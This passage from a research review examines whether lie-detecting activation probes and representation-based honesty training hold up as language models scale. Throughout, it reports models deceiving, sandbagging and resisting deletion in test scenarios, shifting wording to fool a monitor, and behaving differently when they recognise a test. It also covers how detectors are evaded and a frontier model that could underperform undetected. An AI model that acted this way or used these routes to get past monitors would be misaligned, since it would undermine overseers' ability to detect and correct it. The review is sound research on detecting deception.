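Unrelated directions would give an AUROC near 0.5, so a value far below 0.5 does not show that two kinds of deception are unrelated. At 0.15, the probe ranks most deceptive responses below honest ones, and reversing its sign would give 0.85. The average distance from 0.5 is 0.13 at 1B, 0.20 at 4B, 0.14 at 12B and 0.17 at 27B, which shows no trend towards unrelated directions with model size.

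Penalising a model using a probe whose scores are lower for deceptive responses is worse than using one whose scores are unrelated to deception. If a developer subtracted the false-answer probe's score from the 27B model's reward, the penalty would favour deception in situations like those in the belief-contradiction dataset, because deceptive responses there tend to get lower scores than honest ones.

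Ying and colleagues show that one direction can cover many kinds of deception even if probes trained on a single kind transfer poorly to others. Their probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth, including logical, empirical and ethical truth, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies. However, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

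They could also predict how well a probe would transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two probes, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, explained 56% of the variation in transfer. They then weighted each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it:

similarity = wₐᵀ Σ w_b ÷ √[(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ)(w_bᵀ Σ w_b)]

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This version explained 98%. Two probes can look nearly unrelated because they differ along thousands of dimensions where the activations barely vary.

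The general direction may still be a poor target for training. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one type of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. A loss aimed at the general direction could therefore lower a detector's score on many kinds of lies without making the model more truthful.

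Chat training also affects this geometry. Probes trained on the other types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The change from base to chat was much larger than the difference between 8B and 70B.

### The instruction to lie

The main objection to Kumar's results is that the probes may detect the instruction to lie and not the lie. In the false-answer dataset, between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. The probes scored failed and successful lies alike:

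| AUROC on false answers | Successful lies | Failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar acknowledges that this pattern fits a prompt classifier better than a detector of deceptive output, although the probe could also be detecting an intention to deceive. The AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, where a model has done little processing beyond reading the prompt. If the probes mostly classify prompts, the table of principal components describes how Gemma 3 represents an instruction. The same probes are also much less accurate at 27B than at 4B when the prompt asks for an unusual writing style.

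Some probes are trained on data that contain no lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan and colleagues put the same factual statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt and train the probe to predict which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe must rely on how the prompt shapes the model's activations rather than on whether the statement is true.

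Jayabahu tested such probes using a game in which a model is supposed to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't mention the bit, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive.

The game also shows how a probe can rank answers backwards. When the model talks to allies, the true bit and the bit it is supposed to report are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either. In a 9B Gemma 2 model that training had taught to deceive rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information had been there all along. (The prompt states the bit, so the better probe may be reading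 a retained copy of it.)

Every model size needs its own probe, which also complicates every comparison across sizes because refitting a probe can change the results. In Jayabahu, probes refitted for 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same 8B Llama model, while one fixed probe gave 0.875 to 1.000. Much of the apparent difference between the prompts therefore came from refitting. Some of the variation across sizes in Kumar's transfer table may likewise come from differences in the direction each fit produced. Repeating the fits with different training examples at each size would show how much.

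von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured what happens when the prompt gives no clue. They had models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. Seven of the eight earlier probes ranked the answers backwards, which suggests that they were partly tracking obedience.

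von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, along with examples in which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. With the character prompt held constant, it reached 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B. It also stayed at or above 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model on which Kumar's probes transferred worst. The tests differ, but this result makes it less likely that a 27B model has no widely usable direction. Kumar's training data may simply not have led the probes to it.

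The objection applies less to Boxo and colleagues. They used the same prompt for true and false answers, changing only the assigned option, and the prompt didn't tell the models to lie. Probe accuracy still rose with model size. The probes may detect whether the model is defending a claim it represents as false, or something simpler, such as how plausible the argument is.

### Models trained on wrong answers

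Zolfaghari fine-tuned models to give wrong answers instead of instructing them to lie. The study used five models of 1.4B to 9B parameters, training one copy of each on correct answers and another on plausible but incorrect ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 before fine-tuning.

Comparing honest and dishonest fine-tuned copies of a model removes the instruction to lie, but a probe may then detect differences between the copies' weights that are unrelated to honesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data, so that they did not differ in honesty, and probes still separated them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these copies was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated honest from dishonest copies, so the two signals are not the same. But when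 Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the honesty direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so much of what the probe had learned was evidently tied to the wording. Zolfaghari does not claim that the models knew the right answers, so the experiment does not test deception in the usual sense.

In Zolfaghari's measurements, *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread, differed more by model family than by size. It fell to about 1 in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but stayed at or above 60 in Gemma 2 2B and 94 in Gemma 2 9B.

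Within Gemma 2, the minimum rose by 55% from 2B to 9B, almost exactly as much as the width of the residual stream (2,304 to 3,584). That could be a coincidence, since the two models also had different training settings and numbers of examples. Effective rank describes all the variation in the activations, not just the part related to honesty, so a few very large coordinates can push it down to 1 for reasons unrelated to honesty.

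### More readable and more distributed

Deception can become both easier to read and more distributed as models get larger. Suppose honest and deceptive activations in a small model are two standard deviations apart, all along one direction. A probe has an AUROC of 0.92, and deleting that direction lowers it to 0.5. In the earlier example with 100 directions, which could describe a large model, a probe has an AUROC of 0.998, and deleting one direction makes no visible difference. The large model's lies would be easier to detect but harder to remove with a penalty on one direction.

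Evidence that larger models are more readable comes from several model families. Besides the Qwen 2.5 results, Cundy and Gleave's Llama detectors improved slightly between 1B and 70B. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studied nine models from families including Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3, every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. That study concerns sabotage by AI agents, however, and poor scores on the smallest models do not imply that readability keeps improving among the largest.

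The claim that the number of directions grows with model size is based only on Qwen 2.5, without a control for width. The claim that larger models represent different kinds of deception further apart is based only on Gemma 3, and mainly on the difference between the 12B and 27B models. In Kumar's data, the number of principal components needed does not grow steadily with model size.

There is better evidence that large models use more than one signal, whether or not small models do too. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Some of these denials are lies and others are honest, often in identical words. They derived role-play directions by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play, and a knowledge direction by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. On Llama 3.3 70B,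 the role-play directions did no better than random directions at separating lies from honest denials with the same wording. The knowledge direction separated them on two of four models and narrowly on a third. Penalizing a role-play direction could therefore have no effect on this kind of lie.

The studies of this geometry did not involve training models with a probe penalty or any other representation objective, so the link from geometry to training remains an inference. To test it, a developer could penalise the same kind of probe in models of several sizes, then fit a fresh probe to each trained model and count how often the model lies. If the penalised probes stopped detecting deception in the large models, but fresh probes still detected it and the models kept lying, the spread of the signal across many directions would be an obstacle to training at scale.

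## Whether deception detectors hold up as models grow

A deception detector can stop working when the same model lies in a new style or for a new reason, if the detector relied on something that only its training examples had in common. It can also stop working because training has taught the model to evade it. Training the detector on more varied examples may help it handle unfamiliar data, but doesn't remove the model's incentive to evade it.

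Almost all the evidence on model size concerns changes in the data.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

The widest comparison is in *Did you lie?*, from the UK AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under system prompts that either encouraged honesty or used pressure, role-play or direct instruction to encourage lying. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

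Two of the four detectors read activations. The Apollo probe is trained on factual statements placed after honest or dishonest system prompts. For the follow-up probe, the researchers ask the model whether it just lied and read the activations at its yes or no. They tried both linear probes and small neural networks and kept whichever worked best on validation data, so neither probe is always linear. The other two detectors use the model's answers to unrelated questions and its written reasoning.

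All four detectors did better on more capable models. Their rank correlations with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score of capability, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses passed, so 0.5 is chance. Grouping the published scores by capability gives these averages:

| Models | Apollo probe | Follow-up probe |
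|---|---|---|
| 10 least capable | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 10 in the middle | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 11 most capable | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The trend is much less clear for parameter count. The Apollo probe scored 0.89 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.84 on both Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Within the Qwen 3 family, the probe scored 0.64 at 4B, 0.74 at 8B, 0.87 at 14B and 0.74 at 32B. Within Gemma 4, its score rose from 0.79 on the smallest model to 0.95 on the 31B model, while the follow-up probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.68. A study that tested one detector on one model family could therefore have found a rise, a fall or no steady trend.

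Even on the most capable models, the detectors' scores are modest for use in training. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% on the test, a balanced accuracy of 0.88 would mean catching about 77% of lies. That is closer to the 70% at which SOLiD made an 8B model mostly deceptive than to the 90% at which it produced mostly honest models.

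Results at a fixed threshold also depend on how researchers set the threshold. A study by Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that the Apollo probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe averages its scores over a whole response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. If an error like this affected only one model in a comparison, the difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size.

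### Changes in writing style

Kumar reports the clearest case of detectors getting worse with size. Having trained probes on Gemma 3's instructed false answers, Kumar asked the models to write in eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or an academic's, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each. The AUROCs were:

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
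| Average over eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Highest for any style | 0.820 | 0.865 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Lowest for any style | 0.499 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.429 |

At 27B, the probe was no better than chance on average. Kumar attributes this to the probes having learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers. A style instruction overrides these differences, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully. This explanation fits the decline from 4B to 27B but not the result at 1B. Kumar notes that the 1B model followed the style instructions poorly, which should have made its probe the most robust of the four.

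Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the probes' training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The new probes had an average AUROC of 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that the decline with size came entirely from narrow training data.

However, the comparison probes in this second experiment, which had no styled examples in their training data, also did far better than before. These are the averages for the four styles left out of training:

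| | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no styles in training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no styles in training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four other styles in training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27B, almost nine tenths of the improvement came before Kumar added any styled examples. Kumar attributes the difference to the second experiment reading layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27. If that is right, most of the apparent collapse came from reading a fragile layer. The layer may not explain all of it, because the 4B probe also improved by 0.14 between the experiments, and Kumar doesn't mention changing the layer for that model.

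A developer can easily choose a fragile layer by accident, because on unstyled answers so many layers score nearly perfectly that the "best" one is close to arbitrary. Kumar's 95% confidence interval for the best layer of the 27B model runs from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62. More varied test data would help a developer choose, so variety could matter for choosing the layer as well as for fitting the probe. It may have helped here, since Kumar selected layer 34 during the experiment with styled examples.

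In the second experiment, the 27B probe was as robust as the 4B one, with or without styled training data. Kumar did not repeat the experiment at 1B or 12B, so it is unknown whether the rest of the pattern would also disappear. The recovery also does not show that the new probes detect lies, since they may only have become better at recognising the instruction to lie.

### New kinds of lie

Detectors have more trouble with new kinds of lie than with a new style, which leaves the task unchanged. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, research for Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. Their detectors were language models fine-tuned to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied, not activation probes.

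Researchers collected about 200,000 on-policy examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a chess program faces deletion if it plays too well, and in another a spokesperson has to answer questions about a client's criminal record. The researchers first asked each model a question neutrally to learn what it believed, then applied pressure and looked for answers that contradicted that belief.

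In the main test, Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve transfer. Combining writing styles did improve transfer in Kumar's work, probably because a probe trained on four styles was tested on the same false answers to factual questions in a fifth.

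How well a detector worked on a new kind of deception depended on its surface similarity to the kind the detector was trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures in text characters also worked when models made deliberate mistakes at chess, another case of pretending to be less able than they are. Training a detector on factual lies did not help it with role-play.

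Larger models were generally better detectors without fine-tuning, though not at every step up in size. Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the lies. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were near chance. Fine-tuning the 235B model gave inconclusive results, partly because its scores already had little room to improve.

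This trend doesn't show that activations become more informative with size. All the models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves, and a model can answer the third-person question from the transcript and its general knowledge. The lies also differed between models, so comparing sizes on such data changes both the detector and the lies it is tested on. In one family, the 27B model lied less than the 4B model in some settings, but it gave misleading explanations of its own reasoning more often (78% versus 51%).

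*Did you lie?* tested activation detectors on another kind of change, from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training has instilled. Its researchers trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman or a habit of failing maths questions on purpose. The models revealed the secret in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. The detectors were retrained for each model, but the median scores still fell:

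| | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

At the threshold set on ordinary text, the Apollo probe hardly separated lies from honest answers, despite its AUROC of 0.75. At that threshold, it would be almost useless for labelling training data.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe was at chance, so it failed on this type of secret even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that its decline came from the fine-tuning. Nothing in the training rewarded a low detector score, so the experiment did not test evasion. All 13 models were built on two 27B Qwen models,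 so it also cannot show whether the decline grows or shrinks with model size.

### Labels for strategic deception

All of these scores depend on correct labels for which responses are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. A false answer is not enough to establish this, because one also has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

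A language model that gives a false answer could be following a plan or a learned reflex. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. To find out, one could watch what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Telling a plan from a reflex in a language model takes many variations of the same scenario.

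Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying or writing fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but its reply also described the agent's rigid posture and unflinching gaze. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction.

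A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it may have believed the claim. If it did, it was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

These ambiguities may affect small and large models differently. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet the MASK prompts in real use. Larger, newer models generally rated most of the prompts implausible, while Gemma 3 27B more readily accepted them as plausible. The question itself may have made the models more likely to call a prompt implausible. But if a small model treats a scenario as real and a large one treats it as fiction, the same false answer may be a lie from the small model and role-play from the large one. A detector's score could then change with model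 size even if the detector caught real lies equally well in both.

Wrong labels also limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. Let a be the share of supposed lies that are really honest, and b the share of supposedly honest responses that are really lies. If a detector separates true lies from honest responses perfectly and ranks responses within each group at random, its measured score is

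AUROC = 1 − (a + b) / 2

Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels in a dataset where Llama 3.3 70B answers hazardous questions. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If the checker was right every time, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 against the original labels. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, and about a quarter changed, including 46% of those for one type of sycophancy. If label accuracy varies with model size, this alone could produce a trend in AUROC.

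There are several ways around the problem, but Smith and colleagues consider none sufficient. Researchers can look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore its motives, as in *Did you lie?*, but they still need to establish what the model believes. They can fine-tune a belief into a model, but then have to check that the model holds it. They may learn more about a model's beliefs from agents that act as well as talk, although agents' behaviour has more possible explanations.

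Labels for deception are clearest when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But relying on written reasoning means counting a lie as honest whenever the model leaves its intention unstated, and this may become a bigger problem as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. *Did you lie?* acknowledges that testing detectors is also circular. To prove that a response is a lie, researchers need to detect the model's underlying belief, so their test sets leave out the lies that no available method can detect. If more capable models tell more of these lies, detectors will look better than they are.

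### Detector evasion

There is much less evidence on how model size affects evasion. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025), a stress test of activation-based detectors on three models of 7B to 14B parameters, reports no qualitative change with size. Three different models spanning a twofold range of sizes cannot establish a trend, and the paper left lie detection to future work. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a detector penalty in reinforcement learning may lead a model to evade the detector, but that suitable regularisation can prevent this.

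The larger comparisons don't fill this gap. Neither the 31-model study nor Kumar applied training pressure against the detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, but they used the detector, which read the original model's activations, only to label data. When they refitted the probe on the trained models' activations, the rates of undetected deception stayed within the normal variation between training runs. This makes it unlikely that an outdated probe distorted those rates, but it doesn't show how a large model would respond if its reward depended directly on the probe's score.

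## What results from small models can say about frontier models

The largest model researchers are known to have trained with a representation objective is Meta's 405B Llama, released in July 2024. The companies behind the strongest models of late 2026 keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot retrain those models or read their activations. Any claim about how representation training would affect them is an extrapolation from older and mostly much smaller models.

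### The gap in compute, reasoning and architecture

Training compute, where developers publish it, gives a rough idea of the distance between small and frontier models. Meta trained the 405B model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula given earlier. Google trained Gemma 2 27B, the middle model in the burglar study, on 13 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The 405B model therefore used about 18 times as much compute. Outsiders cannot extend the comparison to the closed frontier models of 2026, because their compute figures are not public. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's flagship model, covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but gives no compute figure or parameter count.

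OpenAI trains Astra to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of the models trained with representation objectives answer directly, and Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. In a reasoning model, the decision to deceive may form thousands of tokens after the prompt. A loss that covers only the prompt's activations, as in activation consistency training, could affect the activations at those later tokens only indirectly.

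Astra's architecture may also differ from that of the models studied. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of Astra is a *looped transformer*. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through a layer once. In a looped one, the same block of layers f processes the token several times before the model writes anything:

h′ = h + f(h), then h″ = h′ + f(h′)

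When a model runs the same block more than once, each pass produces a vector that a probe could read, and probe weights fitted to the first pass may not work on the second. The studies of representation objectives used standard transformers, so they give no evidence on this.

Looping also makes size a less reliable guide to capability. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Mixture-of-experts models cause a similar problem because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each token, and a trend with size can look quite different depending on which of these counts is used.

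### What frontier developers have reported

As of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear not to have publicly reported that a representation objective changed deception on held-out tests in a frontier model. This finding is tentative, because a brief mention in a long system card would be easy to miss. It also doesn't mean that no company has tried.

The companies do read activations, but the uses they have published are mostly investigative. Anthropic experimented with several methods of reading them when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns in the activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that an automated pipeline used features for concepts such as deception to flag transcripts during the later stages of that model's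 training. If Anthropic changed the training because of what it found, activations would have influenced the model through people's decisions, not through a loss.

Deception has fallen in at least one frontier model, Astra, on its developer's own tests. OpenAI reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did and failed ten times as often to admit that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes that range from the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and its description of this training doesn't mention a loss on activations. A developer who adds a representation objective to such a model therefore has to show a gain beyond what the other methods already achieve. Results from small open models may overstate that gain, because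 those models had much less honesty training to begin with.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, also says that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

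This statement is about text, not activations. A less revealing chain of thought makes activation detectors more valuable if they work on Astra, but it isn't evidence that they do. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. A less revealing chain of thought may also leave researchers with fewer reliably labelled lies for building these detectors, because the clearest labels come from written reasoning.

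### Honesty before training

Even if a method had the same relative effect at every size, its benefit in a frontier model would depend on how often that model deceives without it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found that a near-final version of Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, according to OpenAI. Halving that rate would remove less than a tenth of a point. (GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.)

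Small models are a poor guide to this baseline. It rose with size in the burglar study and fell with size in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for a trend without instructing the models to lie. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom. In one, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Can Lucy contact Alice? There is no link from Brandon to Anna, so the answer is no. In such cases the model then gets an easier question about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same gap. The *deceptive behaviour score* is

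δ = √(δ₁ · δ₂)

where δ₁ is how often the model gets the hard question wrong and the easy one right, and δ₂ is the same figure for questions that ask whether one person *cannot* contact another. Combining them cancels out a preference for the word "yes". A second score, for *deceptive intention*, measures whether the model consistently leans towards inventing links or towards denying them.

Both scores fell as parameter count rose among the open models, but the trend was weak. R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, was 0.336 for behaviour and 0.360 for intention. Only eight of the 16 models have published sizes. By a rough calculation, eight models would produce an R² of at least 0.336 about one time in eight even if size had no effect. The intention score rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, so newer models were not always more honest.

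Whether deception rises or falls with model capability may depend on how difficult the questions are. The behaviour appeared in the 14.7B model Phi-4 with as few as five people in the chain, but in stronger models only with 20. On the longest chains, weaker models started guessing and their scores dropped, while stronger models' scores kept rising. Deception could therefore appear to fall with capability in a test with short chains and to rise in one with long chains.

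Wu and colleagues concede that the behaviour score alone cannot distinguish a lie from a failure to follow a long chain. They argue that high scores for both behaviour and intention point to deception, because random errors would not favour one kind of answer. But a model that fails to follow a chain might consistently answer as if the chain were complete. Larger models fail in this way less often, so some of the decline with size may not reflect greater honesty.

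### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters here because training might make a model honest only when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, t its deception rate on those, and d its rate on the rest:

measured deception = a · t + (1 − a) · d

In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model both deceive 40% of the time, and training makes them perfectly honest whenever they recognise a test but changes nothing else. If the small model recognises 30% of the test prompts, its measured deception rate falls to 28%. If the large one recognises 90%, its rate falls to 4%. Both models still deceive 40% of the time in real use, even though the test results make the method seem far more effective in the large one.

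Researchers disagree about whether larger models recognise more tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to 15 models with 0.27B to 70B parameters. They report that the distance between the best probe's AUROC and 0.5 grows as a power law of model size. They left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, citing evidence that Qwen models had seen some test sets in training.

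Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe and the same 400 test prompts, but included Qwen and more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
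| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Qwen shows no steady trend, and Gemma 2 gets worse with size on both measures. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from a 1B Llama model. Both studies also chose the best layer using the test prompts, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. These results contradict the claim of a general power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise found a layer with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models, whatever their size or architecture.

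Better evidence shows a weak trend with scale in what models report when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models with 0.5B to 32B parameters could classify conversations as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and models with 2B or fewer were near chance. Instruction tuning mattered more, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research.

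Some of this is only models recognising the format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose purpose was no longer clear from their format, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. But a model that answers honestly whenever it sees a multiple-choice question would distort a deception test just as badly as one that detects it is being tested.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The models may therefore have been reacting to any mention of consequences, and neither experiment measured deception.

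Frontier models seem better at spotting tests than these open models, though the comparison is limited because they were tested on different sets of conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 in 12 models, with the newest model scoring highest in each closed family. Among the Anthropic models, AUROC rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the companies don't publish model sizes, this is a trend with release date and capability rather than size.

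Astra is also more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, its reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. OpenAI reports that Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

OpenAI partly addressed this concern with another test, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued about 54,000 real internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Recognising tests therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement. However, this check misses cases where a model recognises a test without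 writing it down, and Li and colleagues note that what models write gives only a lower bound on their awareness.

### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers would need at least four sizes of one model family to find out whether a representation objective works better in larger models. Manek's Qwen results show why two or three are not enough, since anyone who had stopped at 3B would have reported a steady rise. Llama 3 covers the widest range of sizes but lacks reasoning training. Qwen 3 has it, but the largest model that Hollinsworth and colleagues used was 32B.

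At each size, researchers would train one copy of the model with the representation objective and another with a loss on outputs, using the same prompts. The second copy is essential because larger models may learn more from any kind of honesty training. Both methods should get the same amount of tuning at every size. Holding the KL divergence from the original model equal across sizes and methods would also prevent a method from looking better only because it changed the model more.

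The models' baseline rates of deception should match too. Researchers could choose scenarios for each model in which it deceives about 40% of the time. They would then have to measure the baseline again with new responses, because some of the chosen scenarios will have produced many lies by chance and will produce fewer the second time, even without training. They should also report results on a common set of scenarios, in case the scenarios chosen for different models differ in difficulty.

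The held-out tests should cover several kinds of deception, including some that are easy to label. OpenAI's test with the missing search tool is a good example, because the answer either acknowledges the problem or doesn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a case that is harder to interpret, in which a model learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which could have been a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit that earned rewards. Variants of each test in which a lie would bring no benefit could help distinguish the two, since a habit would be more likely than a plan to persist.

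After training, researchers would fit new detectors to every model to check for detector evasion. They should also compare each model's results on prompts it recognises as tests with its results on prompts it does not. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied probes to existing deception test sets, and these probes are one way to sort the prompts without relying on what the model writes.

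The main analysis could then be a regression on the responses after training:

log[q / (1 − q)] = a + b · log₁₀(size) + c · M + d · M · log₁₀(size)

Here q is the deception rate, and M is 1 for the representation objective and 0 for the loss on outputs. If the coefficient d is negative, the advantage of the representation objective grows with model size. If d is near zero and b is negative, both methods work better on larger models, to about the same degree.

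The number of responses needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of telling two rates p₁ and p₂ apart at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

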